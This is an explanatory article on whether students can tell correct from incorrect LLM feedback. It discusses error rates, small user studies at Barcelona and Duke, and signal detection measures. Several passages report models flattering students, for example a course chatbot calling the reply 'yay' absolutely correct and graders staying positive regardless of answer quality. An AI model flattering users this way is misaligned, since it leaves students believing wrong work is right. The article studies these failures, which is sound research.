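# Can students tell correct from incorrect LLM feedback? How user studies measure the judgement

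## What LLM feedback is and how it can be wrong

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. Teachers and software companies now use LLMs to comment on students' work. The model receives the assignment, the student's answer and often a sample solution, and within seconds writes a few sentences on what is right, what is wrong and what to try next. The term LLM feedback covers such comments on code, proofs, exam answers and essays, whether the student wrote the work or a researcher supplied it.

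Take a beginner's program, in the language Python, that ought to return the average of a list of marks:

```python
def average(marks):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(marks)):
        total = total + marks[i]
    return total / len(marks)
```

For the marks 4, 6 and 8 it returns about 4.67, and the right answer is 6. Suppose a model writes three comments on it:

- The loop starts at position 1, but Python counts positions from 0, so the first mark never enters the total.
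- The loop runs one step past the end of the list, so the program will crash.
- The function has no note explaining what it returns.

The remark about the skipped mark is correct and explains the wrong answer. The remark about the crash is false, because Python's `range` stops one short of its upper limit, so the loop ends on the last mark. It is still plausible, since beginners' loops often do run too far. The remark about the missing note is true, and some teachers would care about it, but adding a note won't make the program work any better. All three remarks contain a claimed issue, meaning a specific fault that the work has, according to the feedback. Only the remark about the crash is incorrect feedback, meaning feedback whose claims about the work or the subject are false.

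### Ways of being wrong

The errors that LLMs invent in real classrooms tend to be mundane. In January 2024, GPT-4 commented on a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich, where one question asked students to interpret a regression coefficient of 0.3021. In ten cases, the student correctly wrote that each extra euro of household income was associated with 0.3021 euros more spending on holidays. The model marked this wrong and gave the correct figure as 30 cents. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) attribute the mistake to the lecturers' sample solution, which gave the amount in cents.

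A model can also miss an issue. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) examines comments that students voted "Poor". In seven cases, the model found nothing wrong with a program that failed its tests.

Praising wrong work goes a step further, because it assures the student that the work is right. SmartTest, a chatbot for a criminal law course at the University of Wollongong in Australia, once asked a student how large a sentence discount a certain guilty plea would earn. The student, apparently still pleased with the praise for the previous answer, typed "yay". The chatbot called this absolutely correct and then gave the answer, 10%. Alimardani and Jane (2025), who built SmartTest, report in *GenAI and the Mirage of Personalised Learning for All* that it usually restated the right answer after such praise, but they worry that students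 stop reading at the praise. Feedback can also mislead when a student reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Imran and Bulathwela (2026) therefore argue in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* that feedback has to assess the reasoning as well as the result.

Another kind of error is misdiagnosis, where the fault is real but the model gets its cause or location wrong. For the averaging program, a model might correctly flag the result as wrong but attribute the error to the division, and advise the student to divide by one less than the number of marks. That change gives 7, but the correct average is 6. Misdiagnosis seems to be common even in fairly recent models. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) reports that four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant, scored between 91.5% and 100% on recognising that a student had made a mistake,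 but only 72.5% to 78% on locating it. An automatic evaluator produced these scores, so the gap between the two tasks is probably more reliable than the exact values.

Finally, a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation. If the student fixes the loop and the model replies that the program now works because `range` includes its upper limit, the verdict is correct, but the student learns something false about Python. Similarly, in 14 comments on a chi-squared calculation (a measure of association between two variables) in the Munich exam, GPT-4 gave one valid formula but explained the steps of another.

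A single comment can mix several of these faults with good advice. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which two experienced instructors examined 30 LLM explanations of logical errors in beginners' programs. Of these, 28 identified at least one logical error, but only 10 had no inaccuracies or omissions. Whether the other 18 count as correct feedback depends on how strictly the researcher defines "correct", and a student asked for a yes-or-no judgement faces the same difficulty.

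### Who decides what is correct

Before researchers can test students' judgement they need to know which comments are correct. This reference answer goes by the name of ground truth.

Researchers can often check feedback on code by running a program. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) examined feedback that included test cases (inputs with expected outputs), which a model had written to expose a student's bug. A test case was valid if the student's program failed it and the teacher's reference solution passed. If both failed, the test case itself was wrong. Of the test cases, 66% were valid, 24% were false alarms, and 10% exposed no difference. These figures don't depend on anyone's opinion, except for any judgement that went into the reference solution. Running a program can show that it fails, but not whether a written explanation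 of the cause is true, so the researchers used another model, GPT-4.1, to judge 442 prose comments.

Tests also depend on what the assignment asks for. The averaging program divides by zero and crashes when given an empty list. A comment pointing this out is accurate, but the crash is a fault only if the assignment allows empty lists. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback* contains twelve similar cases, in which the model criticised something that the course's own examples also did. The researchers decided that the students had made no error, but granted that the criticisms could be considered meaningful.

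Correctness is easier to determine in formal logic. In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) used a computer to list every derivation that 15 rules of inference permit for 32 proof problems from a university tutoring system. They could then check whether a student's step was in the list.

In most subjects, though, the ground truth is an expert's judgement. For the Munich exam, the researcher who also grades the real exam read all 2,389 comments and flagged the faulty ones. A colleague then checked the flags. They disagreed on eight comments and changed the decision on five. That is close agreement, but any fault the first reader missed would probably have gone uncounted. They also defined error broadly, to include anything likely to mislead a first-semester student.

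Researchers can avoid some of this by planting the errors themselves. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), which tests models as tutors in structural engineering, includes student solutions with deliberately inserted errors. Researchers studying students can insert errors into the feedback in the same way. The planted error is then indisputably an error, but the researcher decides how subtle it is, and it may not resemble the errors that models make on their own.

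Feedback on essays and reports is especially hard to check. No test can establish that the argument in a third paragraph needs more development, and two good teachers may disagree about it. People can disagree even about the narrower question of whether a comment fits the text. For the 2024 paper *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments*, Jia, Cui and colleagues asked two annotators to mark hallucinated sentences, meaning ones that contradict the student's report or that nothing in the report can confirm. On one set of 1,430 sentences, the annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One sentence that counted as hallucinated recommended a larger font for the code. The font was too small, but the model had received only the plain text, which doesn't include font size.

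Students' complaints cannot replace expert judgement of whether feedback is correct. *StudentBench* (2026), which compares AI and human tutoring, records how often students disputed an answer but warns that these are disagreements, not verified errors. In the programming study, three of the comments that students voted "Poor" were correct, and the students had applied them in their final submissions.

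### How often it is wrong

The Munich figure is based on the largest number of real classroom comments. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 made at least one error in 167 of the 2,389 comments (7%), although it had the official solutions. It made no errors on 13 of the 38 tasks, while two tasks accounted for 64 errors. In one of those two, the exam had introduced a new table, but the model kept using the old one. About 11% of the comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of the comments on right answers.

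Jia and colleagues found much higher rates when they had two systems comment on 50 reports from a graduate software course. BART, an older and smaller language model that they had trained on instructors' past feedback, hallucinated 27.1% of its output. ChatGPT-4, given five examples in its prompt, hallucinated 23.5%. However, only 9.8% of ChatGPT-4's output contradicted the report, and another 13.7% was uncheckable or irrelevant, so 9.8% is the better guide to how often a student would have read something false.

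SmartTest, which ran on the same version of GPT-4 in late 2023, looks even worse. Between 39.5% and 53.5% of conversations contained an error when students worked through legal scenarios, and between 6.3% and 26.9% when they answered short questions. However, Alimardani and Jane counted conversations rather than individual comments, and they counted as errors replies in which the chatbot praised a partial answer before completing it. Counting by conversation gives a higher error rate. If 7% of comments were wrong and the errors were independent, a conversation with ten comments would contain at least one error about 52% of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

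All of these rates come from models that newer ones have long since surpassed, so they are best read as historical results. The same is true of *TutorGym* (2025), which found that none of four models from 2024 did better than chance at recognising students' incorrect steps.

Yasir and colleagues tested seven somewhat later models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on 10,836 pairs of a proof step and a piece of feedback. Each model generated steps while playing the student, then judged its own steps. All seven made almost no mistakes on steps that lay on the shortest route to the conclusion, but they did much worse on valid steps that took a longer route and on incorrect steps. At the extremes, Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected 13% of the valid longer-route steps and approved 71% of the incorrect ones, while Llama 3.3 rejected 91% (from a small sample) and approved 6%. GPT-4.1 and o3 had error rates of roughly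 30% to 40% on both kinds of step. Much of this seems to reflect a general tendency to approve or to reject. Showing the models the full expert solution made almost no difference.

The approvals could be specific. One model congratulated its simulated student on recognising that "if B then not N" is the contrapositive of "if not B then not N". The correct contrapositive is "if N then B".

The figures are lower for newer models, with exceptions. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models on computer science assignments. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, had an average hallucination rate of 11% across three types of hallucination. The other nine stayed at or below 3% for each type, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had none in 200 comments. However, the judge was also a model, and it may have missed some hallucinations. In an earlier check, it labelled them correctly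 81% of the time, compared with 96% for human coders.

The most recent expert-checked figure from a classroom comes from *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, April 2026). AlGhamdi had Claude Opus 4.6 mark handwritten computer graphics exams, then checked 400 of its comments. Where students had lost marks, 92.8% of the comments were accurate, and where they had full marks, 97.8% were. On drawings with lost marks, only 3 of 11 comments were accurate. AlGhamdi taught the course and was the only coder, and the sample was 20 papers from that one course. For short written answers with a detailed marking scheme, an error rate of a few per cent seems a reasonable guess for a strong 2026 model, but it would be a poor guess for diagrams.

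Incorrect feedback may not disappear as models improve. In results from autumn 2026 on *TrussTutor-Bench*, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0% of the engineering problems and Gemini 4 Argon solved 95.0%, but the models that solved the most problems did not necessarily judge student work most reliably.

### When no teacher reads it first

AlGhamdi checked every report before grades became official, and students could have their work re-marked by hand. The Wollongong tutors went over the correct answers in class after each session with SmartTest. In Munich the platform sent GPT-4's comments straight to students, which keeps staff workload low in a course of 300. Each student there received about 34 comments, of which two or three on average were wrong, with nothing to show which ones.

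A student who accepted all the feedback would have been right 93% of the time and saved a good deal of effort. But the errors were concentrated in feedback on questions that students had got wrong, where they were presumably least able to notice them. Some errors are easy to spot. For example, most students who wrote 0.30 euros will see that 30 cents is the same amount. Herklotz and colleagues were more worried about fluent but false explanations of a concept. False praise may be even harder to notice, because it gives the student no reason to look again.

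The way feedback is worded gives students little help in judging whether it is correct. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), a study of LLM grading in a software engineering course, describes feedback that was positive in tone whatever the quality of the student's answer. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) proposes that a system should tell students when it cannot determine whether a solution is correct. The paper also considers the argument that a tutor's mistakes can be productive, because a student who catches one learns to think critically, but rejects it as a general policy. The argument assumes that the student catches the mistake.

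In research on this question, accepting feedback means judging it correct or acting on it. Students can accept incorrect feedback or reject correct feedback. A student who accepts the incorrect remark about the crash will end the averaging loop one step earlier, and the program will return 2 for the marks 4, 6 and 8. A student who has come to distrust the model and dismisses both remarks, including the correct one about the skipped mark, will still get 4.67.

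## A study of eleven students and four pieces of ChatGPT feedback

A simple way to find out whether students recognise incorrect feedback is to show them some and ask. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025), of the University of Barcelona, did this in *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, which studied whether ChatGPT could act as a teaching assistant in introductory programming courses, available at any hour to students stuck on basic exercises. The same students judged whether each piece of feedback was correct, rated its usefulness and wrote an explanation.

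Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez posted the paper as a preprint in January 2025 and released its third version in May. The computer science bibliography dblp still listed it only as a preprint in November 2025, and no journal or conference version seems to have appeared.

### What the students saw and answered

Eleven students volunteered. The researchers gave them two Python problems with two cases each. Each case consisted of a program written by someone else and ChatGPT's feedback on it. For each problem, the feedback pointed out real issues in one case and false issues in the other. In the Problem 2 case with false issues, the program was correct and ChatGPT had invented the issues.

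For each case, students said whether the feedback was correct and, if they thought it was, rated its usefulness from 1 to 5. They also explained what led them to decide.

| Problem | Issues in the feedback | Judged the feedback correct | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real | 11 of 11 | 4.4 |
| 1 | False | 3 of 9 | 4.0 |
| 2 | Real | 5 of 10 | 3.0 |
| 2 | False | 6 of 10 | 3.7 |

The students did well on Problem 1. All of them accepted the correct feedback, and six of the nine who judged the false feedback rejected it. They did no better than chance on Problem 2, where half accepted the correct feedback and slightly more than half accepted false criticism of a correct program. Over both problems, students accepted the correct feedback in 16 of 21 judgements and the false feedback in 9 of 19.

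With so few people, most of these percentages are very imprecise. For the 6 of 10 who accepted the invented issues, a 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. The result for Problem 1 is stronger than the small sample suggests because the same students judged both pieces of feedback. All nine had accepted the correct feedback, and six of them then rejected the false feedback. If the two pieces had been equally convincing, all six differences would have been in the same direction only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). On Problem 2, the difference between the two cases is one student.

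Four judgements are also missing, since the table has 40 rather than the 44 expected from eleven students and four cases. This matters little on Problem 1, because even if both missing students had accepted the false feedback, the count would be 5 of 11, still well below the 11 of 11 for the correct feedback. On Problem 2, if one more student had accepted the correct feedback and one more had rejected the false feedback, both counts would be 6 of 11.

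So the study is good evidence that students sometimes accept false feedback even when asked directly whether it is correct, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do.

### The usefulness ratings

Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez write that students found correct feedback more useful than false feedback in both problems. In their table, however, the correct feedback for Problem 2 has a mean rating of 3.0 and the false feedback a mean of 3.7. It is hard to say how this discrepancy arose without the individual ratings. The discrepancy matters little, because the 3.0 comes from five people and the 3.7 from six. If one of those five had given a 5 instead of a 1, the mean for the correct feedback would have been 3.8, and the statement in the text would have been right.

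The larger problem is that the mean of 4.0 for the false feedback on Problem 1 comes only from the three students it had convinced. The six who recognised it as false gave no rating, so the average leaves out their opinion of it, which may have been low. Comparing this mean with the 4.4 for correct feedback makes it seem that students found the two about equally useful, which is surely misleading when two-thirds of them had rejected the false feedback as wrong.

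The ratings measure only how useful the feedback seemed to students who already believed it, and including the other students could change the results. If every student who rejected a piece of feedback had rated it 1, the means for Problem 1 would be 4.4 for the correct feedback and 2.0 for the false feedback, widening the gap from 0.4 points to 2.4. For Problem 2, the means would be 2.0 for the correct feedback and 2.6 for the false feedback, so the false feedback would still score higher. This assumption is extreme, since a student might reject a comment as inaccurate and still find part of it helpful. Even if every student had answered, usefulness scores might not show whether feedback is correct.

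### The reasons students gave

Some students said they had run the code. Others deferred to ChatGPT, and some distrusted feedback because it contained no code. Of these approaches, only running the code provides evidence about the program.

Even running the code only partly shows students whether the feedback is correct. It refutes the false remark that the averaging program will crash, but it doesn't show that the skipped mark causes the wrong answer. When the program is correct, as in Problem 2's false case, a successful run is reassuring, but the student may still wonder whether ChatGPT's feedback applies to an input they didn't try.

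A student who always defers to ChatGPT will accept all four pieces of feedback and be right about two of them. A student who rejects any feedback without code will do well if the false feedback in a study happens to lack code, and badly if the correct feedback does. Either way, the student hasn't judged whether the claimed issue exists.

Counting the reasons students gave is risky because of how the researchers asked for them. The third question suggested sample answers, so a student who had judged on a vague impression could easily have picked one that sounded sensible. Students also wrote their reasons after deciding, so their answers can't show whether they ran the program before making up their minds or only afterwards, to confirm the decision. A think-aloud study, where students say their thoughts while they work, could show this. The written answers do show that students had these reasons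 available, but they are weaker evidence that the reasons produced the judgements.

### What the four cases can support

The study has only one correct and one incorrect piece of feedback for each problem. Any difference in how students judged two pieces might therefore come from whether the feedback was correct or from something else, such as its length, how hard the program is to follow, or whether it includes code. A researcher who had used only Problem 1 would have concluded that students are quite good at spotting false feedback, while one who had used only Problem 2 would have concluded that they can't do it at all. The study needed more pieces of feedback, since adding students would not have fixed this problem.

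One of the two pieces of feedback that counted as correct was incomplete, which makes students' answers about it ambiguous. Suppose that the averaging program had a second bug and a comment mentioned only the skipped mark. A student who noticed the second bug might well answer that the feedback was not correct. The researchers would count this as a failure to recognise correct feedback, even though the student had found a bug that the feedback didn't mention. Asking whether each claimed problem existed in the program would have avoided the ambiguity, as would asking separately whether anything was missing.

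Students judged programs that other people had written, whereas in ordinary use they would ask about their own, and this difference could bias the results in either direction. Someone reading a stranger's program has to work out what each line is for before judging whether a criticism is fair, which should make false criticism harder to reject. But a student whose own program has just failed may be tired, short of time and ready to try whatever ChatGPT proposes. They will then see whether the change works, which the volunteers in Barcelona could learn only if they chose to try it.

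The share of false feedback was also artificial. Half of the cases were false, which is sensible in an experiment, since otherwise there would be hardly any false feedback to study. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* followed 215 students through a Python course in autumn 2025. When GPT-4.1 judged 442 hints that the smaller model GPT-4o mini had written for students, it labelled 409 helpful, 24 vague and only 9 (2.0%) incorrect. If those labels are accurate, a student who believed every hint would have been right 98% of the time, compared with half the time in the Barcelona study. To estimate how often students are misled in a course, we would therefore need to know how often the feedback there is wrong, as well as the 47% acceptance rate for false feedback.

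Despite its weaknesses, the Barcelona study asked about correctness directly, while larger classroom studies mostly record other things. The Python course produced 6,693 submissions, their test results and weekly surveys about how useful students found the feedback, but these don't show whether a student believed a particular hint. In the web development course in *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, a "Poor" vote might mean that the message was false, unclear or just unhelpful.

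### ChatGPT's errors, then and since

The same paper evaluated feedback from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, both now obsolete. GPT-4 Turbo did much better, but Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez concluded that it was not ready for real courses because it could produce incorrect information that students might not detect. They also designed a prompt that made the model give its feedback in a fixed structure, so that a program could do part of the checking. The program's checks give a lower bound on how much of the feedback is wrong, since a comment can pass them and still contain a mistake.

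Later models continued to report nonexistent faults in correct programs, at least for a while. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one, and asked whether each program met the requirement. The models could not run the code. GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4 Turbo, rejected 26% of the correct programs in one widely used set of tasks when asked only for a yes or no. When also asked to explain and fix any fault, it rejected 73% of the same programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, rejected between 26% and 62%, depending on the tasks and the prompt.

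The effect of the longer prompt is particularly relevant to teaching because tutors are meant to explain faults and suggest repairs. The longer prompt also made the models less likely to approve buggy programs in many of the tests, so a designer who simply tells the model to be less critical may get more false praise.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 of the explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. Of these, 48% were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an input that would demonstrate it. Another 14% were about breaking a requirement that the task didn't contain, and 13% were about a supposed mistake at a boundary, such as a loop that stops one step too early or too late. Complaints about style were rare. A student can test for a boundary mistake by running the program on a short list, but has to reread the assignment to find out whether a requirement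 was invented.

Software can prevent some of these errors before a student sees them. The Python and web development courses generated feedback only for programs that had failed the teacher's tests, so students whose programs passed never received a list of invented faults. With adequate tests, this rule would have kept the false feedback on Problem 2 from reaching anyone. It would not prevent a false diagnosis of a program that is broken. For those cases, Jin and Chen propose running the original program and the model's suggested repair on the same tests to see whether the repair fixes anything.

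## Measuring discrimination separately from the tendency to accept

A student who accepts every piece of feedback without reading it scores 100% on correct feedback and 0% on false feedback. This student's overall score would be 50% in a study where half of the feedback is false, but 93% on the Munich exam. So the percentage of correct judgements depends not only on how well students can tell correct feedback from false, but also on how much of the feedback is false and how readily they accept it.

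The percentage can mislead even when the mix is fixed. Suppose three students each judge ten correct comments and ten false ones:

| Student | Correct comments accepted | False comments accepted | Judgements correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 9 | 5 | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Neutral | 7 | 3 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Wary | 5 | 1 | 70% | 1.28 | 0.64 |

All three students judge 14 of the 20 comments correctly. But the trusting student accepts half of the false comments and the wary student rejects half of the correct ones, so a teacher would give them opposite advice. The last two columns show this difference using d′ ("d-prime") and c, two measures from signal detection theory.

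### Two numbers instead of one

Psychologists first used signal detection theory to study perception, such as how well people hear a faint tone. A listener who answers yes at the slightest suspicion catches more of the tones but also reports tones that never sounded. The theory separates how well the listener hears from how willing the listener is to say yes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), a standard guide to the calculations, lists applications from lie detection to medical diagnosis.

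Applied to feedback, the theory assumes that each comment strikes the student as more or less convincing, and that the student accepts it if it is convincing enough. The cut-off is the student's criterion. Correct comments are more convincing on average, but some false ones are more convincing than some correct ones, so no cut-off gets everything right. Two rates describe the outcome. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct feedback that students accept. The false-acceptance rate, F, is the share of false feedback that they accept. Then:

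d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

The first formula measures discrimination, which is the difference between how convincing the student finds correct comments and false ones, on average, in standard deviations. A value of 0 means the student cannot tell them apart. The second formula measures response bias, c. A negative c means the student tends to accept comments, a positive c means the student tends to reject them, and 0 means the student has neither tendency.

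Subtracting F from H is a simpler way to measure discrimination, but it gives 40 percentage points for all three students in the table. The neutral student has a lower d′ because, on a normal curve, the step from 30% to 70% is smaller than the step from 50% to 90%. d′ is based on the assumptions that convincingness follows a normal curve for both kinds of feedback and that the two curves have the same spread. Researchers cannot check either assumption from yes-or-no answers alone, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out. If the assumptions fail, d′ will also vary with bias.

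The distinction matters for anyone trying to make students more careful. A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes might reduce F simply because students reject more feedback, both correct and incorrect. H would then fall too, and d′ would not change. Similarly, Stanislaw and Todorov cite research in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones.

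AI assistance can also shift the criterion without changing accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had help based on GPT-4 output that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy and d′ did not differ reliably between the groups. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence before saying that the theme was there. The estimated shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation (c was 0.34 lower than for people working alone). LLM feedback usually includes an explanation, so the result may also apply there, but c in this experiment measures readiness to see a theme rather than readiness to accept the AI's advice.

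### The Barcelona counts

In Barcelona, Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez counted 16 acceptances in 21 judgements of correct feedback and 9 in 19 judgements of false feedback. So H is 0.762 and F is 0.474, with z values of 0.71 and −0.07. This gives a d′ of about 0.78 and a c of about −0.32.

Under the theory's assumptions, a d′ of 0.78 means that a student shown one correct and one false piece of feedback side by side would pick the correct one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The negative c means that the students leaned towards accepting feedback.

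These figures are only an illustration. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 27% to 68% for F and about 0 to 1.6 for d′. The interval for c includes 0, so even the lean towards accepting is uncertain. The true uncertainty is larger, because these intervals treat the 40 judgements as independent when they came from eleven people.

Pooling students' answers can also understate their discrimination. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only across people with similar discrimination and similar bias. Two students might both have a d′ of 2, one very trusting (c = −1) and the other very wary (c = 1). Their pooled acceptance rates would be 74% for correct feedback and 26% for false feedback, which gives a d′ of only 1.28.

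In the Barcelona study, the two problems differed in d′ at least as much as the students may have. On Problem 1, H is 1, so z(H) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total number of judgements. With this correction, d′ is about 2.1 for Problem 1 and −0.2 for Problem 2, so the pooled value of 0.78 is not close to either.

### Engineering students and GPT-5.1's solutions

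*Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), a study at Duke University, produced much better results. Deutsch and Oca first looked for questions that GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, got wrong. They gave it screenshots of multiple-choice questions from two standard tests of basic physics concepts, repeating each question 100 times. It answered 76% correctly in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. Its errors were often consistent, and on two mechanics questions it chose the same wrong option all 100 times.

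Deutsch and Oca then put four of its solutions into an online survey, which 38 engineering students completed. Each solution consisted of the chosen option and a short rationale. The students judged whether each was correct and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. They were told not to use AI.

| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
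| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted wrong solutions in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected right ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%). With H at 0.789 and F at 0.079, d′ is about 2.2 and c is about 0.30. Discrimination was far better than in Barcelona, and the students leaned towards rejecting solutions. In the side-by-side test, this d′ would correspond to picking the right solution about 94% of the time.

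The paper is inconsistent about which error was more common. The results section describes students as less accurate at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but the discussion reports the opposite, which matches the counts. The paper concludes that engineering students do not reliably detect such errors. This seems too strong, since students caught the error in 70 of 76 judgements. Their apparent caution about accepting solutions is less certain, because 12 of the 16 rejections of correct solutions came from one question. Students could take part if they had studied either mechanics or electricity and magnetism, so some may have been judging a subject they had never taken.

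Deutsch and Oca also found that students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgements (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.025). The score counted both kinds of error, but most errors were rejections of right solutions. Students accepted wrong solutions only six times in the whole study, so the correlation cannot show that frequent users were more gullible. The correlation may also arise because students who find physics hard use AI more. With 38 students, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to just below zero.

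Students would probably do worse with feedback on their own work. The Duke students could solve the multiple-choice question themselves and compare answers, so a student who got B when the model chose C could reject the solution without finding the flaw in its rationale. Students can't check feedback on their own work this way, because they have already given their best answer and the feedback is about what is wrong with it. If the claimed issue is real, the student has probably overlooked or misunderstood something, and the same misunderstanding may make the correct comment look false. A false comment on correct work is perhaps easier to reject, but only for a student who knows why the work is correct. Feedback may also make several claims, some true and some false, whereas each Duke solution had one answer to check.

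People may also be attached to their own answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgement, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where the AI was right and in 20% of cases where it was wrong. Treating these rates as H and F gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people discriminated poorly and leaned heavily towards rejecting. Few of them were students judging explanations of their mistakes, and a beginner may defer to a chatbot where a dermatologist would not. Still, the result suggests that the lean towards accepting in Barcelona may not carry over to students' own programs.

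### Confidence and calibration

A student who often misjudges feedback is at less risk if they know when they are unsure, because they can then run the program or ask a teacher. A student is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 80% of the judgements they make with 80% confidence are correct. If only 60% are correct, the student is overconfident.

Researchers can summarise how closely stated confidence matches accuracy as expected calibration error. They sort the judgements into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of judgements. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, used this measure in a study of people labelling medical images. Some participants gave a probability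 instead of a yes or no, which let the researchers correct for people's systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of a rare cell type.

Calibration is different from discrimination. If half the feedback in a study is false, a student who accepts all of it and reports being 50% sure each time is perfectly calibrated but has a d′ of 0.

The Duke ratings can't be used to calculate a calibration error, because "high" confidence doesn't correspond to a particular percentage. Deutsch and Oca report that most ratings were high whether or not the judgement was right, and that several of the six acceptances of wrong solutions were rated high. They interpret this as overconfidence. It suggests that the students' confidence was a poor guide to which judgements were wrong. But 130 of the 152 judgements (86%) were correct, so a student who was always highly confident would usually have had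 good reason to be. Whether 86% is too low for "high" confidence depends on what the students meant by "high".

They also asked students how confident they were in general about detecting AI errors. More confident students tended to score lower, but the correlation was weak enough (−0.30, p = 0.066) that it could easily be due to chance.

Researchers can also combine confidence ratings with the yes-or-no answers. Three levels of confidence then give a six-point scale, from surely wrong to surely right. Researchers can place the cut-off at any of the five gaps on this scale and calculate H and F each time. The five pairs of rates trace a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination without assuming that the two kinds of feedback have the same spread. A future study could do this with almost no extra effort, though it would still need many more than four solutions.

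### How much accepted feedback is false

H and F describe how students respond to correct and to false feedback, but a teacher may care more about how much of what students end up believing is false. That also depends on how common false feedback is. If q is the share of all feedback that is false, Bayes' rule gives:

share of accepted feedback that is false = qF / (qF + (1 − q)H)

The table applies the Barcelona rates to 1,000 comments, first with half of them false, as in the experiment, and then with 7% false, as in Munich.

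| False comments | False and accepted | Correct and accepted | Share of accepted comments that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 237 | 381 | 38% |
| 70 (7%) | 33 | 709 | 4.5% |

The students' ability is the same in both rows. The share falls from 38% to 4.5% only because the model made fewer errors. With the Duke rates, it would fall from 9% to 0.7%.

The rejected comments are more troubling. If 7% of 1,000 comments are false, students with the Barcelona rates reject 37 false comments and 221 correct ones, so about 86% of the comments they reject are correct. Including the 33 false comments they accept, they make 254 mistakes, compared with 70 for a student who accepted every comment.

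A lean towards accepting can therefore be sensible, and a high false-acceptance rate does not show, on its own, that students are being careless. If 7% of comments are false and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a student with the Barcelona d′ would be right most often by accepting practically every comment. Even a student with the Duke d′ would do best to accept about half of the false comments, because with a stricter cut-off they would reject more additional correct comments than false ones. The two kinds of mistake may well not be equally bad, however. Accepting a false explanation of a concept could do lasting harm, while a student who wrongly rejects a style suggestion loses little.

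### Whether rarer errors are harder to catch

The 4.5% figure assumes that students would still accept 47% of false comments when such comments are rare. Research on other tasks suggests they might accept a larger share. When airport screeners look for weapons or radiologists look for tumours, targets are rare, and people miss a larger share of them than when targets are common. Accepting a false comment would be the equivalent of missing a target.

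Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed 16 people traffic clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard. People missed 18.2% of the hazards when half of the clips contained one, and 39.7% when only 4% did. False alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, and d′ did not change significantly. People could still see the difference between hazards and ordinary traffic, but they needed more evidence before reporting a hazard.

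This pattern is well established for visual search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, found that rare targets produced a large shift in criterion but no reliable change in d′. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be somewhat inflated.

Some of the misses may come from haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people searching for rare targets often knew they had just missed one and could correct the mistake if given the chance. But haste doesn't seem to explain the road results. When Kosovicheva and colleagues let participants change their answers, participants still missed 34.1% of rare hazards and 18.0% of common ones. Warning people about the effect and telling them to look out for rare hazards made no significant difference either.

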